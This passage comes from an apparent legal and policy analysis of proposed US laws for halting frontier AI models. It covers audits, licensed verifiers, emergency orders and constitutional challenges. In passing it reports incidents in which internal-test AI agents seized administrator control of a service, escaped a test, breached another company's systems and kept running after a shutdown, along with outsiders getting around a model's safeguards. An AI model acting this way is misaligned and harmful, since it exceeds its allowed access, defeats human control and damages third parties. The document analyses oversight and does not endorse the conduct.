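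The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake, because training methods keep improving. A developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power could fall below the thresholds, and the law would no longer cover it.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, as the Illinois audit will. Unlike in Illinois, the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the under secretary, so a developer could not pass by promising very little. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, though the developer could restrict copying and note-taking. The bill is slightly inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted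 copy of anything it redacts for publication.

Very large developers would also have to choose an "independent verification organization" licensed by the under secretary. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards and management are good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

"Good enough" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because the likelihood of catastrophe is so uncertain. It could also be too lenient. If a model seemed likely to cure several major diseases, its developer could argue that a substantial chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

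At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and could see the unredacted report and supporting materials. In the earlier biological example, officials would probably get the red-teaming transcripts if the verifier had used them. The bill does not expressly let government scientists run the model themselves.

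The bill also does not directly require a developer to make the recommended fixes, although the under secretary's regulations might make some of them mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom is right, because without such a power a developer could receive the same bad report every six months and keep selling the model.

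Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over the models they assess. They could lose their licences if a model they had verified proved unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. This rule sensibly encourages verifiers to look hard for weaknesses, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable one, making the serious ones harder to notice.

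### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to developers in all three tiers. An order could cover only certain users or uses, or could allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. The secretary could therefore in effect require a fix, by keeping a model offline until the developer installed a better filter.

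The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last no more than 45 days. The secretary could not issue a second one based on the same facts.

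Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one on 5 March, the secretary has until 4 April to hold the hearing and decide. If the secretary decides on 4 April, the order lapses on 11 April unless a final order has replaced it. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information it is based on. This disclosure requirement has no exception for classified evidence, which could cause problems if the case relied on the NSA's secret tests.

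A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and reasons. If the secretary has published testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding.

Every order must list the conditions the developer has to meet to restore the model. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to any request to lift it. Under these rules, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to do to restore Fable.

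The provisions on courts are much less satisfactory. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order, and it could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so under section 8 it could have ended before any judge considered the evidence. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional, but that may not cover a complaint that a particular order was politically motivated.

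Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A company with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $100 million a day, so it might consider paying the penalty instead of complying. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to 10 years in prison.

Section 8 orders would also cover later versions made by modifying the model's weights, and new models trained largely on its outputs. But an earlier saved version is not a modification of the model, so the order would probably have to name it separately. Officials should probably do this routinely, because in July OpenAI found another saved version still running after the shutdown.

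#### How high the threshold is

The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm is not close. A model on sale that gives usable help with a biological weapon would then meet the test today, even if nobody used it to make a weapon for years. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and officials might then have to wait until they knew of a plot. Congress should remove the doubt, which it could do with one sentence.

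The definition also handles existing AI models better than NIST's draft guidance does in one respect. It excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's dangerous answers just by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones. The developer might still try, because another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a competitor's chatbot is available to the public.

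#### The only federal means

According to the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action on that ground under any other law would be unenforceable unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the developer could sue to stop it.

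This would prevent officials from using an export control letter to avoid the hearing and written reasons, but only if imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of why they acted. BIS could still send a letter based on the risk that Chinese military intelligence would obtain a model, which was one of the grounds for the June order. The FTC could still act against a false safety claim. Officials with weak evidence of a catastrophe might therefore prefer the older laws, which would give the developer fewer protections than section 8.

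The clause could also prevent some useful actions. It covers anything that has the "effect" of limiting a model's deployment, so a developer might argue that CISA could no longer tell federal agencies to disconnect a model that was about to cause a catastrophe. Congress probably does not intend that.

### The November revisions and the bill's prospects

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft. The safety provisions became a separate bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing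 in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December.

The revised version that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let states keep stronger laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting, and that developers would face new disclosure and audit duties when AI systems do most of the work of building new models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Audits of this work would be useful because it happens inside the company, where a review tied to releases would miss it. But Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, has not agreed to the changes, and a Republican president would be less likely to sign the bill without his support.

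Supporters of regulation also want changes that the published revisions may not include. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is partly right. The July text lets any member of the public report a serious incident to the under secretary in confidence, so an employee could have reported that agents had escaped a test. But confidential reporting doesn't cover other violations, and the text doesn't protect the employee from being fired. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill's limits on state laws would survive if a court struck down its transparency duties.

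### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced it on 23 July, and the bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation.

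The duty to keep a working off switch is the best part of the bill, because it would help even if officials never issued an order.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, a new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it just after release, when people are most likely to find flaws. The bill would work better if courts or the department treated a whole product line as one system.

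A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The bill apparently would not have covered that breach, because it began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January, which seems unlikely. It may do better in the next Congress. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and Moran will co-chair the new AI safety caucus.

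### Compulsory testing

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the NSA's pre-release review of frontier models compulsory. This would solve the main problem with EO 14409, which lets developers decline to take part. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it would need help from other agencies to judge biological dangers. The review also would not cover flaws discovered after release unless the government could reopen it.

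The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would assign the testing to the Energy Department, whose laboratories have experts in nuclear and biological weapons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

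This is a clearer right of access to the model than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But the ban on release applies only to developers that don't comply with the programme. If a developer gave the department everything it asked for and its model failed every test, the department would write a report, but the developer could still release the model.

Under the bill, Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could act on a bad result. The bill's defenders could call it a first step, since it would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Waiting for a second law was reasonable in 2025, but it is less reasonable now that models have broken into other companies' systems.

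### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

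The bill would avoid many of the difficulties of judging safeguards, because it would ban a system however well its filters worked. Its effect would depend almost entirely on the list of traits that make a system illegal. If the list includes abilities that current models have, the government would have to take widely used products off the market. Crowell & Moring note bipartisan interest in superintelligence bans, but this one seems too broad to pass soon. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

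### Two cases under each bill

The first case resembles Anthropic's in June 2026. A developer has released a model, outsiders have found a way around its safeguards, and the developer and the government disagree about how serious the flaw is.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order a quick outside assessment if the developer was in the top tier. The commerce secretary could halt the model only by determining that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show if the flaw exposed only a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic maintained, but officials would have a much stronger case if they had evidence that the same technique could unlock the model's full hacking abilities.

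The second case resembles the Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased model attacked another company during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act is well suited to such a case because it covers development and internal use. It makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident, with no exception for tests. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as loss of control, the company would have had to tell the under secretary by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that its repairs had restored control.

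An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The breach killed nobody, so meeting the threshold would have required predicting a billion-dollar attack. That prediction might have been reasonable by 13 July, with hundreds of agents breaking into real systems, but probably not on 5 July, when an order would have done the most good.

| Bill and agency | Released model with a disputed flaw | Unreleased model that does harm in a test | Status on 5 December 2026 |
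|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Commerce) | Outside assessment; a halt or limits only for imminent catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours; a halt under the same high threshold | House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Homeland Security) | Slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, though a flaw that has hurt nobody may not count | Apparently none | House Homeland Security Committee |
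| American AI Security Act (NSA) | Review before release might find the flaw | Probably none, if the company plans no release | Neither chamber has passed it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Energy) | Tests and a report, but no order to fix the model | Access to the model, but no power to halt its use | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (new department) | Illegal if the model has a banned trait, whatever its safeguards | Same, and the pause might have prevented its training | Neither chamber has passed it |

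### What developers have proposed

The annual audits in OpenAI's plan for the democratic governance of frontier AI are similar to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of compliance. They would do much less than the Act's licensed verifiers, who would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. Under either proposal, an audit could show that the developer had broken its own rules, but someone other than the auditor would have to stop the model.

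Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the government to have the power to block deployment, which goes further than OpenAI's audits. Anthropic is the only company that the government has forced to take frontier models offline, but its complaints in June were mainly about the missing evidence and the low standard for acting, so they are consistent with Amodei's position. A power over deployment alone would cover Anthropic's case but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI never planned to deploy the model that did most of the damage.

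### The main objections

The most serious objection to a power to halt models is that it could be misused for political ends. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who under section 8 could overrule the under secretary for AI security. A secretary who wanted to punish a developer could take its main product offline for up to 45 days, and would have picked the hearing officer. The bill requires a report to Congress within three days of each order, which would at least make such an abuse visible. Letting a judge review a provisional order within about 10 days, as banking law does, would protect against abuse much better. Giving the power to Homeland Security would not solve the problem, because its secretary also answers to the president.

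Compulsory NSA review could delay every covered release, even of harmless models, if the agency had too few testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to wait to release models, but outside verification would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due on 28 August. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so some might not have one until late 2028. The emergency power would apply immediately, so the first orders would probably rest on less evidence than later ones.

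The objection that regulation favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, over small ones is weak against the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's most expensive duty falls only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. The objection is stronger against a compulsory review before release, since a three-month wait would hurt a start-up with one product more than it would hurt Google. The more realistic danger in the FRONTIER Act is that verifiers would depend on a handful of very large developers as their only customers for this work. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent, but it would let developers choose their verifiers.

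## Constitutional limits on audits and orders

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer could still challenge an inspection or an order under the Constitution. Mark and Scher's framework is the most useful guide to such challenges. They conclude that the courts would uphold restrictions on dangerous models if Congress wrote them carefully. Their general conclusion seems right, but some of their arguments are weaker than they appear, and they do not discuss inspections or juries.

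### Inspections and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, even though a statute authorised the inspection.

Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. Inspectors don't need evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every frontier developer once a year. A judge can also issue the warrant without first hearing from the company. In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant. Firefighters, for example, can enter a burning building without one and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. If a developer's AI agents were attacking another company's servers, inspectors could similarly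 argue that they didn't need a warrant to enter.

The Court has also made an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the statute must limit when, where and how officials inspect. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

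AI development would almost certainly not qualify today, because no federal law regulates it closely and the oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year. The government's best counterargument is based on *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections. The Court refused to make an industry's history of regulation decisive, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify. If Congress passed a detailed inspection law, the government could reasonably compare a frontier developer to a nuclear plant. But relying on this argument would be unwise when a warrant is so easy to get.

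*Patel* also suggests a good procedure for demanding records. Los Angeles police could demand a hotel's guest register and arrest an owner who refused. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Police who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. An AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs and weights immediately but give it a day or two to object before handing them over.

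Subpoenas for documents face a looser test, the one the Court applied to the salt producers in 1950. Officials don't enter the premises, and the company can object in court before it risks a penalty. A company also can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to people. A subpoena is therefore the safest way to get red-teaming transcripts. Customers' conversations are more difficult, because in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much, so officials should ask for them only when they need them.

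### Whether the agency has the power

Courts have become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not clearly authorise the Environmental Protection Agency to move electricity generation away from coal.

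In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency has been consistent. BIS has not been consistent, since it advised companies for years that using software in the cloud was not an export. The government could reply that *Loper Bright* interprets the general law on court review of agencies, from which ECRA exempts most export decisions. That technical point is fair, but it probably would not persuade a judge to accept a strained reading.

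The most important recent ruling on emergency economic powers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that these words do not authorise tariffs. Only three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

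The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. That may help the government in an AI case, particularly since the dissenters would have relaxed the doctrine in foreign affairs. But the tariffs failed on the statute's text alone, so a weaker doctrine would not save an order to halt a model under a law about producing weapons or navigating by radio. Mark and Scher had "no doubt" that an AI licensing system would raise a major question. They may have been too confident about the doctrine, but their conclusion that Congress must act looks stronger now.

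The government could correctly argue that an order against one or two models is much less important in its immediate effect than a licensing system, but a court would also consider how far the claimed power extends. If BIS can withdraw a model because foreigners can use it over the internet, it can do the same to a great deal of other software.

The tariff ruling did not weaken the powers that IEEPA lists, such as prohibiting exports, so an order cutting off foreign users would have better support in the statute's text than the tariffs had.

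In a case like Anthropic's, the government would first have to defend a doubtful reading of the export rules. Under a statute such as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it would mainly have to prove that the model was dangerous enough. Judges are more likely to trust officials on how dangerous a model is than on what a statute means.

A new statute could also save time. Mark and Scher calculate that an important regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. An exemption makes sense for technical standards that go out of date quickly, but less sense for the basic definition of a dangerous model, because outsiders may have useful comments on it. An order to a single developer usually isn't a regulation, so it avoids these delays.

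### Whether weights and answers are speech

A developer ordered to withdraw its model would probably argue that the order violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not model weights, which people can't read. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that an encryption program's source code was speech. According to Mark and Scher, the court denied this protection to machine-readable object code, which they compare to weights. But the panel expressly took no position on object code, and the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Their conclusion about weights is plausible, but *Bernstein* gives it little support.

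The First Amendment may apply even if model weights are not speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because a burden on the tools of publishing is also a burden on the press. A developer could make a similar argument about AI models, since people use them to write and learn. EFF, a digital rights group that challenged export controls on encryption in the 1990s, regards controls on AI models as especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

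Mark and Scher think courts would treat a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

First Amendment protection may depend on what the order forbids. Breaking into a server is conduct, even if an agent does it by writing text, so the First Amendment would be a weak defence for tests like those that led to the Hugging Face breach. In the biological example, an order to block answers about making a virus more dangerous would restrict speech because of its content, so the government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, and the order would still allow most uses of the model. Shutting down the whole model would be harder to justify if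 a filter would be enough to block those answers.

For the biological case, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The decision helps the government, but less than Mark and Scher suggest, because the ban covered people who knowingly worked with those groups, while a developer usually doesn't know who is asking its model about viruses.

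A better precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data. But Congress had passed a law specifically about TikTok and given the company months to comply, so an official acting alone under an older law could not expect the same deference.

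### Prior restraint, compelled reports and retaliation

An order that stops a developer from publishing weights might be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher would require the government to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before it could suppress AI research. The phrase comes from an opinion by only two justices in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, so the standard is less settled than they imply.

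They expect a milder test for a licensing system, based on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. If the *Freedman* test applied, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable because a developer might wait up to 45 days before a court could review an order.

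Requiring a developer to report its test results raises a different First Amendment problem, because the government may not freely force companies to speak. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed categories, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions. A developer's statement about whether its model poses a "catastrophic risk" may also be partly opinion, unlike a count of successful jailbreaks. The government's position is therefore strongest when it asks for results and incidents and receives them in confidence instead of making the company publish them.

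An otherwise valid order is also unconstitutional if officials issue it to punish criticism. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Anthropic failed only on the last point. In the California case, Judge Lin found that the speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to prove it would have acted anyway.

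Officials would be wise to prepare for the stricter California approach. If they record the technical evidence before they act, and treat other developers' equally dangerous models the same way, they can show that the company's politics didn't affect their decision. Insulting the company on social media makes that harder to show, although the D.C. Circuit thought such rhetoric is rarely a good basis for judging whether an action is lawful.

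A developer with no history of criticising the government could argue instead that officials had singled it out irrationally. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue an Illinois village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from her in exchange for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Mark and Scher doubt that such a claim would work for an AI developer. They are probably right, because the government needs only a rational reason for treating a developer differently, and its model's unusual hacking ability would be one.

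### Orders that come before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

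The government can act before holding a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize food they believed was rotten without a prior hearing. A closer precedent for AI is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which upheld orders that closed strip mines immediately. The statute described the dangers fairly specifically, and a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

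Courts can still disagree about how much notice and opportunity to respond the government owes a company, as two rulings about Anthropic show. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government needed a specific reason for urgency to skip advance notice, and that citing national security was not enough. Without such a reason, the government had to give Anthropic the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit found no violation in the other designation because the department had promptly notified Anthropic, explained its reasons and let it contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

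Judge Lin's reasoning seems better where there is time for even a brief exchange. As she noted, Anthropic could easily have corrected the defense department's mistaken fear about models already running on military systems if officials had asked. Officials judging a jailbreak over a weekend could make similar mistakes. But if AI agents were attacking a hospital's network, the order should come before any exchange.

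Mark and Scher call due process concerns about licensing "negligible" in their summary, although their later chapter is more cautious. They concentrate on when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, which the California case suggests is too narrow. Judge Lin found a protected interest because the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work, and did so without deciding whether the company had any right to its existing contracts. A developer whose model the government publicly calls a threat might make a similar claim even if its licence had expired.

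### Payment for property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Mark and Scher don't discuss this requirement, but a developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model would raise it.

The government would probably not have to pay compensation for a temporary halt. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that courts should judge such cases on their circumstances. The owner of a model would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government ordered its weights permanently deleted. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court held that Virginia did not have to pay for the value of cedar trees it ordered destroyed because they carried a disease harmful to apple orchards. That argument is good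 if the model itself is the danger, but weaker if encrypting the weights would have been enough.

Inspections can also raise a takings issue. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it distinguished that right from ordinary health and safety inspections. Giving examiners access to a frontier developer would probably not be a taking if the access served a real safety purpose.

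The key case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A pesticide company had given the government test data, some of it while a statute promised confidentiality. The Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking, but that the company had no takings claim over data it submitted when the law made no such promise. An AI law should therefore state from the start who may see a developer's records and what officials may publish. The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a takings claim rarely stops an urgent order.

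### Penalties and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose a civil penalty for fraud through its own judge, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury in federal court. An agency that accused an AI developer of lying about its tests would face the same limit if it tried to fine the company without going to court.

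The government could reply that breaking an AI safety order is a new regulatory offence, unlike fraud, which courts have tried for centuries. In 1977 the Court let an agency impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The government has a further defence for penalties under export law, because Congress has long let officials handle many disputes over foreign trade. Congress could avoid the argument by requiring the government to sue for large penalties in federal court. This would not delay an emergency order to stop, because the right to a jury applies only to the penalty.

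### Two orders tested

Suppose officials learn on a Friday afternoon that a public model may help people attack power companies. In one version, they send the developer a letter under an old export law, ordering the company to withdraw the model within five hours. The letter includes no evidence, end date or way to respond. In the other version, a new statute lets officials halt the model for 14 days. They send written findings with the order and hold a hearing within two days. The developer can go to court within ten days.

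| What a court would ask | Unexplained letter | Time-limited order |
|---|---|---|
| Did Congress grant the power? | Doubtful, especially for use over the internet | Yes, if the model meets the statute's definition |
| Does the order restrict too much speech? | Hard to defend without standards or reasons | Easier to defend, particularly if officials explain why a filter would not be enough |
| Were officials punishing criticism? | The company can point to the silence about evidence | The findings help, unless other evidence contradicts them |
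| Was the hearing soon enough? | Probably not, once the immediate emergency has passed | Probably, if the danger was urgent |
| Must the government pay? | Probably not for a short halt | Probably not |
| Can the agency fine a company that disobeys? | Perhaps, under the foreign trade argument | Safest if a court imposes the penalty |

The letter resembles the one Anthropic received in June. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the June letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Such a letter might still keep a model offline for a while, because a judge with little evidence could hesitate to restore access to a possibly dangerous model.

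Good procedure would not make the second order lawful if it rested on the old export law. President Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the day after he ordered it, but he still lost in court because no statute gave him the power. But officials who have only the old law can attach their reasons to the order, set an end date and offer a hearing on Monday. These steps would remove several of the developer's best arguments and might also show the officials that they had made a mistake.
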